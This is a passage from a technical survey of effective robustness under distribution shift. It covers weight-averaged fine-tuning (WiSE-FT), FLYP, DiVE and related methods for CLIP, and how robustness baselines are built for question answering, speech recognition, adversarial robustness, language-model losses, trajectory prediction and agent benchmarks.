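Wortsman and colleagues' own method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and then moves its weights part of the way back:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ(pretrained) + α · θ(fine-tuned)

The formula applies to each weight separately and produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original. Both sets of weights belong to one training path, and accuracy stays high at every point between them. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives a model no better than guessing.

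The table shows one large CLIP model as α goes from 0 (zero-shot) to 1 (fine-tuned). The shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The values of ρ are calculated from the published accuracies, and the fitted line is extrapolated at the highest accuracies.

| α | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
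| 0 | 76.6 | 73.3 | 70.5 | +5.8 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 76.5 | +3.7 |
| 0.4 | 86.2 | 77.3 | 79.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | +1.8 |
| 0.6 | 87.1 | 76.0 | 79.2 | +1.1 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 | 78.4 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | −0.1 |

The averaged model at α = 0.4 has the same ID accuracy as the fine-tuned model at α = 1, but is 8.7 points more accurate under the shifts. The gain ranges from 2.4 points on ImageNetV2 to 15.3 on ImageNet-A. Moving 40% of the way to the fine-tuned weights is therefore enough to match their ImageNet accuracy, and much of the change that lowers OOD accuracy isn't needed for the task.

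At α = 0.5 the averaged model meets all three conditions but loses some of the zero-shot model's advantage. The zero-shot model avoids about half of the drop that the line predicts on ImageNetV2, and the averaged model avoids about a fifth.

Averaging the weights gives 86.8% ID and 76.9% OOD accuracy, well above the 81.4% and 71.0% that choosing between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models by coin flip for each picture would give. The case where only the output layer is fine-tuned partly explains this, because averaging weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. The fine-tuned model was more accurate and more confident on ImageNet, as the zero-shot model was under the shifts, so the averaged scores tended to favor the more accurate model's prediction. Wortsman and colleagues leave open why averaging also works for whole networks.

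On some shifts, the method raises accuracy without raising ρ. Averaging at α = 0.5 raised a CLIP model's accuracy from 98.6% to 99.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.9% to 97.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The fitted baseline for CIFAR-10.1 predicts nearly all of the gain on that dataset, and ρ is close to zero before and after averaging. On FMoW satellite images, however, ID accuracy fell by 0.3 points while accuracy in the worst-performing region rose by 3.5 points, so ρ must have increased.

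### Why a whole curve is better evidence than one point

A single model may lie above the baseline because of a lucky training run or because the line fits badly at its ID accuracy. It may also outperform a competitor only because the competitor was trained with poor settings. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten epochs at two learning rates, ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points and OOD accuracy by as much as 8. A new method could therefore seem to gain as much as 8 points because the plain model had the wrong learning rate, even though the plain model's ImageNet accuracy would be barely affected.

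Varying α produces a curve of ID and OOD accuracies without further training. If one method's curve is above another's throughout, its advantage doesn't depend on a fitted line or on sacrificing ID accuracy. Wortsman's team varied the learning rate, the length of training and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, but no setting beat the best WiSE-FT curve. The only other technique to reach it also averages weights, by keeping a running average during training.

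The points on a curve aren't independent evidence, because they all come from the same two sets of weights and the same test images. Measuring how much the curve varies requires repeated fine-tuning runs. The left end is high because zero-shot CLIP has a high ρ, so a fair judgment depends mainly on the right end, where ID accuracy matches that of the fine-tuned model.

Different training settings often gave nearly the same WiSE-FT curve, so the curve at first looked like a limit. *Model soups* (2022) went beyond it by averaging the weights of many models fine-tuned with different settings. Averaging the result with the initial weights raised OOD accuracy further. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) applied WiSE-FT to models from another fine-tuning method, and also trained a new model to imitate a WiSE-FT model.

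### Choosing α without the shifted pictures

Choosing α by its accuracy on the OOD test set means tuning on that set, so ρ then partly reflects the tuning. The "optimal α" results for WiSE-FT have this problem. They use the best α for each column separately, so the 87.1% ID accuracy and the 77.4% OOD average listed for the large CLIP model come from different models. The model with 77.4% OOD accuracy has 85.7% ID accuracy. This is half a point below plain fine-tuning, so the model fails the third condition.

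Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. For the two CLIP models they examined most closely, average OOD accuracy at α = 0.5 is only about half a point lower than at the best α. The gap is larger on some test sets, such as 2.4 points on ImageNet-A for the smaller model. On the YTBB-Robust video frames, the zero-shot model scored 95.8%, the α = 0.5 model 89.7% and the fine-tuned model 66.5%, so almost no fine-tuning would have been better there.

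One can also choose α using held-out ID images, which is fair but favours values closer to plain fine-tuning. For the smaller CLIP model, ID accuracy is highest (82.6%) with α between 0.65 and 0.75, where the OOD average is 59.8 to 61.4%. At α = 0.5, ID accuracy is 81.7% and the OOD average is 63.0%. A paper should fix the rule for choosing α in advance and publish the whole curve, so that readers can see how much accuracy the choice gives up.

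### Fine-tuning with the pretraining objective

Plain fine-tuning also changes the model's training task. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, but fine-tuning usually trains it to choose among fixed classes. FLYP, the method introduced in *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), keeps the original task. It turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a dog" and continues to train both the image and text networks.

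In a batch of pictures with embeddings fᵢ (the lists of numbers that the image network produces) and captions with embeddings gⱼ, the loss for picture i is

−log [ exp(fᵢ·gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fᵢ·gⱼ) ]

plus the same expression with pictures and captions swapped. It is small when a picture is closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch. The table gives the results for a CLIP model on ImageNet, with and without weight averaging. OOD accuracy is the average over the same five shifts as before, and the team chose α on ID validation data.

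| Method | ID (%) | OOD (%) | ID, averaged weights (%) | OOD, averaged weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | | |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| Penalty on distance from pretrained weights | 81.6 | 57.9 | 82.2 | 58.9 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.2 |

FLYP clearly beats plain fine-tuning on both ID and OOD accuracy. Without averaging, its advantage over LP-FT is less clear, because its ID accuracy is higher but its OOD accuracy is 0.3 points lower. LP-FT would therefore have the higher ρ under a baseline that rises with ID accuracy. With averaging, FLYP beats LP-FT on both accuracies.

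Fine-tuning with the original objective can still reduce effective robustness. BASIC-L, a model similar to CLIP, lost OOD accuracy when another team fine-tuned it with a contrastive loss. Wortsman and colleagues recovered more than 7 points by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones, which also raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 points.

Goyal and colleagues tested which parts of FLYP matter. On the iWildCam wildlife pictures, replacing the contrastive loss with ordinary classification while still training both networks lowered the ID score by 2 points and the OOD score by 0.6. Freezing the text network lowered them by 2.5 and 1.3 points. Using one caption template instead of 80 made no difference on ImageNet. When a batch contains several pictures of the same class, FLYP wrongly pushes each picture away from the others' captions. Most surprisingly, correcting this apparent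 flaw lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a two-class tissue dataset. They conclude that matching the pretraining process exactly is important, but they can't explain why.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, argue that even FLYP distorts what CLIP has learned, because it changes the relative positions of the embeddings. Their method, DiVE, tries to move all the embeddings by the same amount in the same direction, so that the differences between them stay the same. It adds two penalties to FLYP's loss, both calculated on a separate set of captioned pictures. One applies when an embedding's movement differs from the average movement, and the other when a picture and its caption move differently.

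They measured how well fine-tuning preserved the pattern of similarities between embeddings, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. FLYP scored 0.825 and DiVE 0.981. DiVE also had the highest average OOD accuracy in their comparison. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the penalties may also help in other ways.

The table applies the three conditions to their ImageNet results, which include accuracies but not ρ or τ. ARF adds training on captioned images to FLYP, and SnD penalises any movement of the image embeddings. The WiSE-FT row (α = 0.5) uses Wortsman's results and compares them with that team's own fine-tuned model.

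| Method | ID (%) | Average τ against plain fine-tuning | Average τ against zero-shot | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | | −3.8 | +0.8 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | +5.4 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| FLYP | 82.2 | +4.6 | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| ARF | 82.7 | +6.4 | +2.6 | +0.6 |
| SnD | 82.4 | +5.8 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| DiVE | 82.5 | +8.3 | +4.5 | +1.9 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | +9.2 | +4.9 | +1.9 |

All the methods keep ID accuracy and have a positive average τ. On ImageNetV2, however, their values of ρ are barely distinguishable from one another or from that of plain fine-tuning, given the usual noise of half a point to a point. The zero-shot model has a ρ of +6.5, and every method keeps less than a third of that. On ImageNet-R, by contrast, the line predicted only about 50% for the best model without extra data in the 2020 testbed, so even the plainly fine-tuned CLIP model, at 66%, is probably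 far above the line. DiVE reaches 77%, nearly the same as the zero-shot model.

DiVE has not clearly superseded the older methods. FLYP with averaged weights reached the same OOD average, 63.2%, in Goyal's experiments, with ID accuracy 0.4 points higher and no extra captions. Suzuki and colleagues report that DiVE can benefit from weight averaging too, so the fair comparison is between the averaged versions. LP-FT is now mainly a baseline for CLIP, but is still useful for pretrained networks that have no text from which to build a head.

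*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) also lists accuracies instead of ρ or τ in its ImageNet comparison. WiSE-FT and FLYP have nearly equal ID accuracy, 82.5% and 82.6%, but WiSE-FT averages 66.6% on three shifts and FLYP 64.7%, so WiSE-FT's ρ is about 2 points higher on average. Neither model classifies more than about one in 10,000 images correctly after an attacker has altered them, so their robustness to natural shifts doesn't protect them against tampering. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which shares its main title with Goyal's paper, addresses tampering. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons both use a CLIP model from 2021, so they don't show how these methods rank on newer pretrained models.

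Most of these experiments fine-tune on ImageNet, but Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, compared methods on much smaller fine-tuning sets. They chose average τ, measured against the pretrained model, instead of ρ because τ allows direct comparisons between methods. The best overall approach averaged the weights of four models: the pretrained one, a plainly fine-tuned one, and two fine-tuned with penalties against forgetting. For the LAION-2B model, linear probing did best. This fits Kumar's theory that leaving the features alone works better when they are good and the shift is large.

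## Uses in language, speech and other tasks

Researchers can calculate effective robustness for any task with a numerical score, but outside image classification they have to decide again which score, plotting scale and reference test set to use, and which models define ordinary performance. The table shows these choices in five other areas. Of these, only the studies of question answering and adversarial robustness use a fitted baseline in the same way as the image studies.

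| Task | Score | Scale | Reference | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Word overlap with the correct answer (F1) | Logit | Questions on Wikipedia articles | Line through fully fine-tuned models |
| Speech recognition | Word error rate | Plain or relative errors | Clean read speech | One system with equal reference error |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under attack | Plain percentages | Original pictures, familiar attack | Line through adversarially trained models |
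| Language-model pretraining | Loss | Logarithm, after subtracting a floor | Any dataset | One curve per pretraining dataset |
| Trajectory prediction | Position errors, misses and collisions | Ratios | Familiar driving scenarios | A naive predictor, or the same model without a shift |

### Question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested over 350 models on 16 datasets in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. The reference dataset is SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia articles. The other 15 include passages from Amazon reviews, news, medical articles and English exams from China.

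F1 gives partial credit. If the correct answer is "15 April 1912" and the model answers "April 1912", all of the model's words are correct (a precision of 1), but it has given only two of the three correct words (a recall of 2/3). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 1 × (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

Awadalla and colleagues averaged F1 over the questions in each dataset, then over the 15 shifted datasets, and plotted the result against F1 on SQuAD on logit axes. The logit here only stretches the scale to make the trend roughly straight. It doesn't represent the odds of being right, as it does for accuracy, because F1 isn't a share of correct answers. People reach an F1 of only about 95 on SQuAD, so the practical ceiling is also lower than the 100 that the logit assumes.

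The baseline is a line through fully fine-tuned models. These have an extra layer that marks where the answer begins and ends in the passage, and training on SQuAD updates all their weights. Compared with this baseline, the other ways of adapting a language model gave these results:

- Zero-shot models, which see no SQuAD examples, were well above the line. So were models using in-context learning, which puts one or four solved examples in the prompt and leaves the weights alone.
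- Few-shot models, fine-tuned on 16 to 1,024 examples, split into two groups. Those with the answer-marking layer followed roughly the same trend as fully fine-tuned models, while those that learned to write the answer as text were above it.
- Parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, which train a small number of weights and freeze the rest, were no more or less robust than training all the weights.
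- RXF and FreeLB, two training methods intended to improve robustness, gave no noticeable gain.

Fine-tuning the GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 raised their F1 on SQuAD but lowered their effective robustness, much as CLIP's fell with more ImageNet pictures. In-context learning had higher effective robustness than full fine-tuning, but it wasn't better on shifted questions. The best model of each kind had about the same F1 on them, and the fully fine-tuned one was over 10 points ahead on SQuAD.

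As in the comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models, the reference dataset favours one group, because the zero-shot models never trained on SQuAD. The study doesn't use a second reference dataset to test how much this matters.

Some of the 15 datasets also differ from the average. On a new set of Wikipedia questions, all models scored nearly as well as on SQuAD, so they had little room to score above the baseline. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with Google search results, most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage. The team cut the passages to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) for in-context learning, which may have removed some answers, but they describe no such cut for zero-shot models. On DROP, which also uses Wikipedia passages, scores rose much faster once models passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD. A single straight line fitted to those scores would make some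 models look robust only because the trend bends.

### Speech recognition

Speech researchers usually report the word error rate:

WER = (substituted + missing + inserted words) / words in the correct transcript

In speech recognition, a lower word error rate (WER) is better, so effective robustness would be the predicted WER minus the measured WER. A system that inserts many words can have a WER above 100%, which makes 1 − WER negative and its logit undefined. Using a logarithmic scale for WER avoids this problem, provided that no system has zero errors.

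*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) introduced Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on a broad range of audio, and compared it with wav2vec 2.0, a system trained on LibriSpeech. Both had a word error rate (WER) of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings. The table shows results on some of the other test sets.

| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 WER (%) | Whisper WER (%) | Difference (points) | Relative reduction (%) |
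|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artie | 24.5 | 6.2 | 18.3 | 74.7 |
| CHiME6 | 65.8 | 25.5 | 40.3 | 61.2 |
| WSJ | 7.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 49.4 |
| AMI SDM1 | 67.6 | 36.4 | 31.2 | 46.2 |
| LibriSpeech Other | 6.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 16.1 |
| Average of all 13 | 29.3 | 12.8 | 16.5 | 55.2 |

Whisper gains more on AMI SDM1 than on Artie in percentage points, but less in relative terms. The 55.2% error reduction is the average of the 13 relative reductions. Calculating the reduction from the average error rates instead gives 56.3%.

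The Whisper paper calls this a comparison of effective robustness. It needs no fitted line because the two systems have equal error on the reference set, but it doesn't show how far either system is from a typical one. If wav2vec 2.0 is unusually fragile, the comparison overstates how unusual Whisper is. Such fragility probably doesn't explain the result, though, because the smallest Whisper model was roughly as good on the other datasets as the best LibriSpeech-trained system, despite a much higher LibriSpeech error of 6.7%.

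A correct transcript can still differ from the reference in spelling or punctuation, so the team standardised all transcripts before counting errors. This cut WER by up to half on several datasets. The team developed the standardisation rules by looking for cases that unfairly penalised Whisper, and they warn that the rules may favour its style.

The reference mismatch also applies here, because only wav2vec 2.0 was trained on LibriSpeech. The Whisper team regards zero-shot testing as the fairer comparison with people, who are usually tested without practising on recordings from the same source. The best LibriSpeech-trained systems had reached 1.4% error on LibriSpeech's clean recordings, against a reported 5.8% for people, but made far more errors than people on other datasets. The best Whisper models roughly matched a human transcriber on LibriSpeech and the other datasets, although that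 comparison involved only one person.

### Adversarial robustness under a shift

A model that resists attacks on familiar pictures can lose that protection on new ones. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured this with robust accuracy, the share of pictures a model still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them within set limits. In-distribution (ID) robustness is robust accuracy on the original test pictures against the kind of attack used in training. To measure out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, the researchers changed either the pictures, in 23 ways, or the attack, in six ways.

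Li and colleagues evaluated 706 models, including 187 published ones, and fitted the baseline to models trained to resist attacks. They could not use standard models for this because those have almost no robust accuracy. A model with zero effective robustness is therefore typical of robust models, not of standard ones. An earlier leaderboard, RobustBench, had reported a linear trend from 39 models on three shifts, which Li and colleagues considered too narrow a basis for reliable prediction.

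In-distribution (ID) robustness predicted robustness on most of the shifted image datasets well, with R² above 0.9. The fit was worse for noise, fog and contrast. When the attack changed, the fit depended on how similar the new attack was to the old one. For two very different attacks, R² was close to zero on CIFAR-10, so a residual from that fit is little evidence of effective robustness.

Li and colleagues fitted their lines to plain percentages. Working backwards from their CIFAR-10 results for changed pictures gives approximately

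predicted OOD robustness = 0.71 × ID robustness − 5.3

This line predicts a negative value when ID robustness is below about 7.5%, so a model with no robustness would get about +5 points of effective robustness. The team marks the result as invalid for such models. The problem also affects a model trained only against colour changes, which has the highest effective robustness in one of their comparisons (+2.6) but labels only 3.4% of the attacked, shifted pictures correctly. A conventional adversarially trained model has an effective robustness of +0.2 and labels 30.2% correctly.

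The choice of scale matters even more at high robustness. The team extended the lines to 100% ID robustness and got ceilings of 66% OOD robustness on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet when the images change. They concluded that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high OOD robustness. But the most robust CIFAR-10 model in their main table reaches only 70.7% ID robustness. At 90% ID robustness, the line on linear axes predicts 59% OOD robustness, while a line on logit axes that matches it at 50% and 70% predicts 68%. The logit line rises to 100% OOD robustness at 100% ID robustness, so the ceiling is largely a result of the axes. Within the measured range, it is safer to say that ten more points of ID robustness bring roughly seven more points of OOD robustness.

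Some methods do much better than the trend when the attack changes. One of them, HE, rescales the network's features and weights to a fixed length. A matched pair makes its advantage clear without any fitted line:

| Model (same architecture) | ID robustness (%) | Changed pictures (%) | Changed attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional adversarial training | 53.5 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| HE | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |

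### Losses in language-model pretraining

Language models learn to predict the next token in a text. Their loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* found that losses on different datasets follow a shifted power law, and *LLMs on the Line* (2025) studied what changes the curve. For losses Lₓ and Lᵧ on two datasets, the relation is

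Lᵧ = K · (Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + Eᵧ

where K and κ are fitted constants, and Eₓ and Eᵧ are estimates of the lowest loss that models trained on the given data could reach. Subtracting these floors and taking logarithms makes the curve a straight line:

ln(Lᵧ − Eᵧ) = ln K + κ · ln(Lₓ − Eₓ)

*LLMs on the Line* reports, based on more than 6,000 checkpoints, that the pretraining data largely determines the curve, while model size, context length and optimiser settings barely affect it. Even Llama and Mamba, two very different architectures, followed nearly the same curve when trained on the same data. This resembles Fang's finding that CLIP's robustness comes from its training images. However, the evidence comes mostly from small models. The ones listed as trained from scratch have 59 to 420 million parameters.

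The role of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is less clear. The conclusion of the first version of *LLMs on the Line* lists it as a dominant factor alongside the data, but the abstract in the ICML conference record lists it among the factors with limited impact. Tokenizers can also change the average loss per token without changing the quality of the predictions. If a passage has a total loss of 300, the average is 3.0 with 100 tokens and 2.5 with 120.

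Unlike effective robustness, a loss-to-loss fit doesn't require one dataset to be in-distribution, and *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* redraws its plots with a different dataset on the horizontal axis. The fit also gives each pretraining dataset its own curve, so the useful comparison is between curves. A model's distance from its own curve doesn't show whether its data was a good choice. In one version of the fit, each point combines two models trained on different datasets with equal compute. The fit is meant for forecasting, and its predictions remained accurate at 20 times the largest compute budget used to make it.

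A lower loss also doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct answer on every two-choice question. It is always right, and its loss is 0.51. Another model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on 80% of the questions and 0.1 on the rest. Its loss is lower, at 0.47, but it is right only 80% of the time. A model can therefore have a lower loss than the curve predicts and still have negative effective robustness in accuracy.

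### Trajectory prediction without a fitted line

Self-driving cars have to predict where other road users will go. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) built three shifts for this task by splitting about 45,000 recorded driving scenarios. They held out scenarios with many irrelevant road users for one shift, a high safety risk for another, and unusual road layouts for the third. For each shift, they trained models on the remaining scenarios and tested them on the held-out ones.

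Like the inventors of effective robustness, Navarro and colleagues wanted to avoid rewarding a weak model that loses little because it had little to lose. Instead of a fitted line, they use two references. Quality compares a model with a naive predictor that knows only the car's own past movement, with no map or other road users. Stability compares the model with a counterpart of the same design trained and tested on a random division of the scenarios. For each of five error measures, they calculate

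ratio = reference's error / model's error

separately on seen and unseen scenarios. They take the square root of the product of the two ratios, then average over the five measures. A score above 1 means that the model does better than the reference. The table averages the published scores over the three shifts.

| Model | Quality, no shift | Quality, with shifts | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 3.03 | 2.80 | 0.95 |
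| AutoBot | 2.76 | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.31 | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.84 | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive predictor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Quality ranks the models in the same order with and without a shift, so it mostly measures how good they are at ordinary prediction. If two models both make 20% more errors on unseen scenarios than on seen ones, but one makes half as many errors as the other on both, its quality is twice as high. A fitted baseline would instead show whether a 20% increase is normal for a model with that error on seen scenarios.

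Stability is closer to robustness but doesn't isolate the effect of the shift either, because half of each score comes from seen scenarios. On the safety-risk shift, Wayformer's error in the final predicted position was 11.5% higher on unseen scenarios than on seen ones, yet its stability was 1.03. The naive predictor scored 1.19 on the road-layout shift, largely because its position errors on both seen and unseen scenarios were lower than under the random division. The test scenarios differ too, so stability can't be used to separate the effect of harder scenarios from that of unfamiliar ones. Each model was also trained only once per division, so chance differences between training runs could also affect the scores.

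The approach takes much less work than fitting a baseline, so it is reasonable for a field with few comparable models. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the reference is hard to choose. One that assumes a car keeps its current velocity would be easier to interpret than a small trained network, but it would be so weak that differences between good models would be less informative. To calculate effective robustness, one could train many ordinary predictors of different sizes on the same scenarios, then fit their errors on unseen scenarios against their errors on seen ones, using logarithmic axes.

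### Language models and agents in 2026

Four evaluations from 2026 test language models or agents (systems that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) under changed conditions, but none fits a proper baseline.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) comes closest. It runs ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with and without disturbances. It then fits lines relating the models' relative loss of performance to a general capability index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, rather than to their scores on the undisturbed tasks. The lines therefore show whether more capable models lose less, not whether a model loses less than its ordinary score predicts.

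Two models in the study, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max, can be compared without a baseline, like the two speech recognisers, because both scored 64.0 on the undisturbed tasks of one benchmark. Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much as Hunyuan-3-High under disturbance. However, the equal scores are imprecise because there were only 25 tasks. If each task is passed or failed once, a score of 64% is uncertain by nearly 20 points either way.

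The other three are further from a baseline:

- *AgentHijack* (2026) reports the plain drop for agents that operate a computer. One model's success rate fell from 24.21% to 18.74% when the team corrupted its environment.
- *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) fits a separate regression for each model to explain which games it wins, so the regressions don't predict one model's score from those of others.
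- *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports the best accuracy on five of six shifted question sets for its fine-tuning method, but the method also had the best ID accuracy, which might account for some or all of the gain.

A baseline for current language models would need a reference equally familiar to all of them, which is hard to find when developers don't publish their training data. It would be more manageable to start with one open model, fine-tune copies of it for different lengths of time and on different amounts of the same data, and fit the baseline to those copies.
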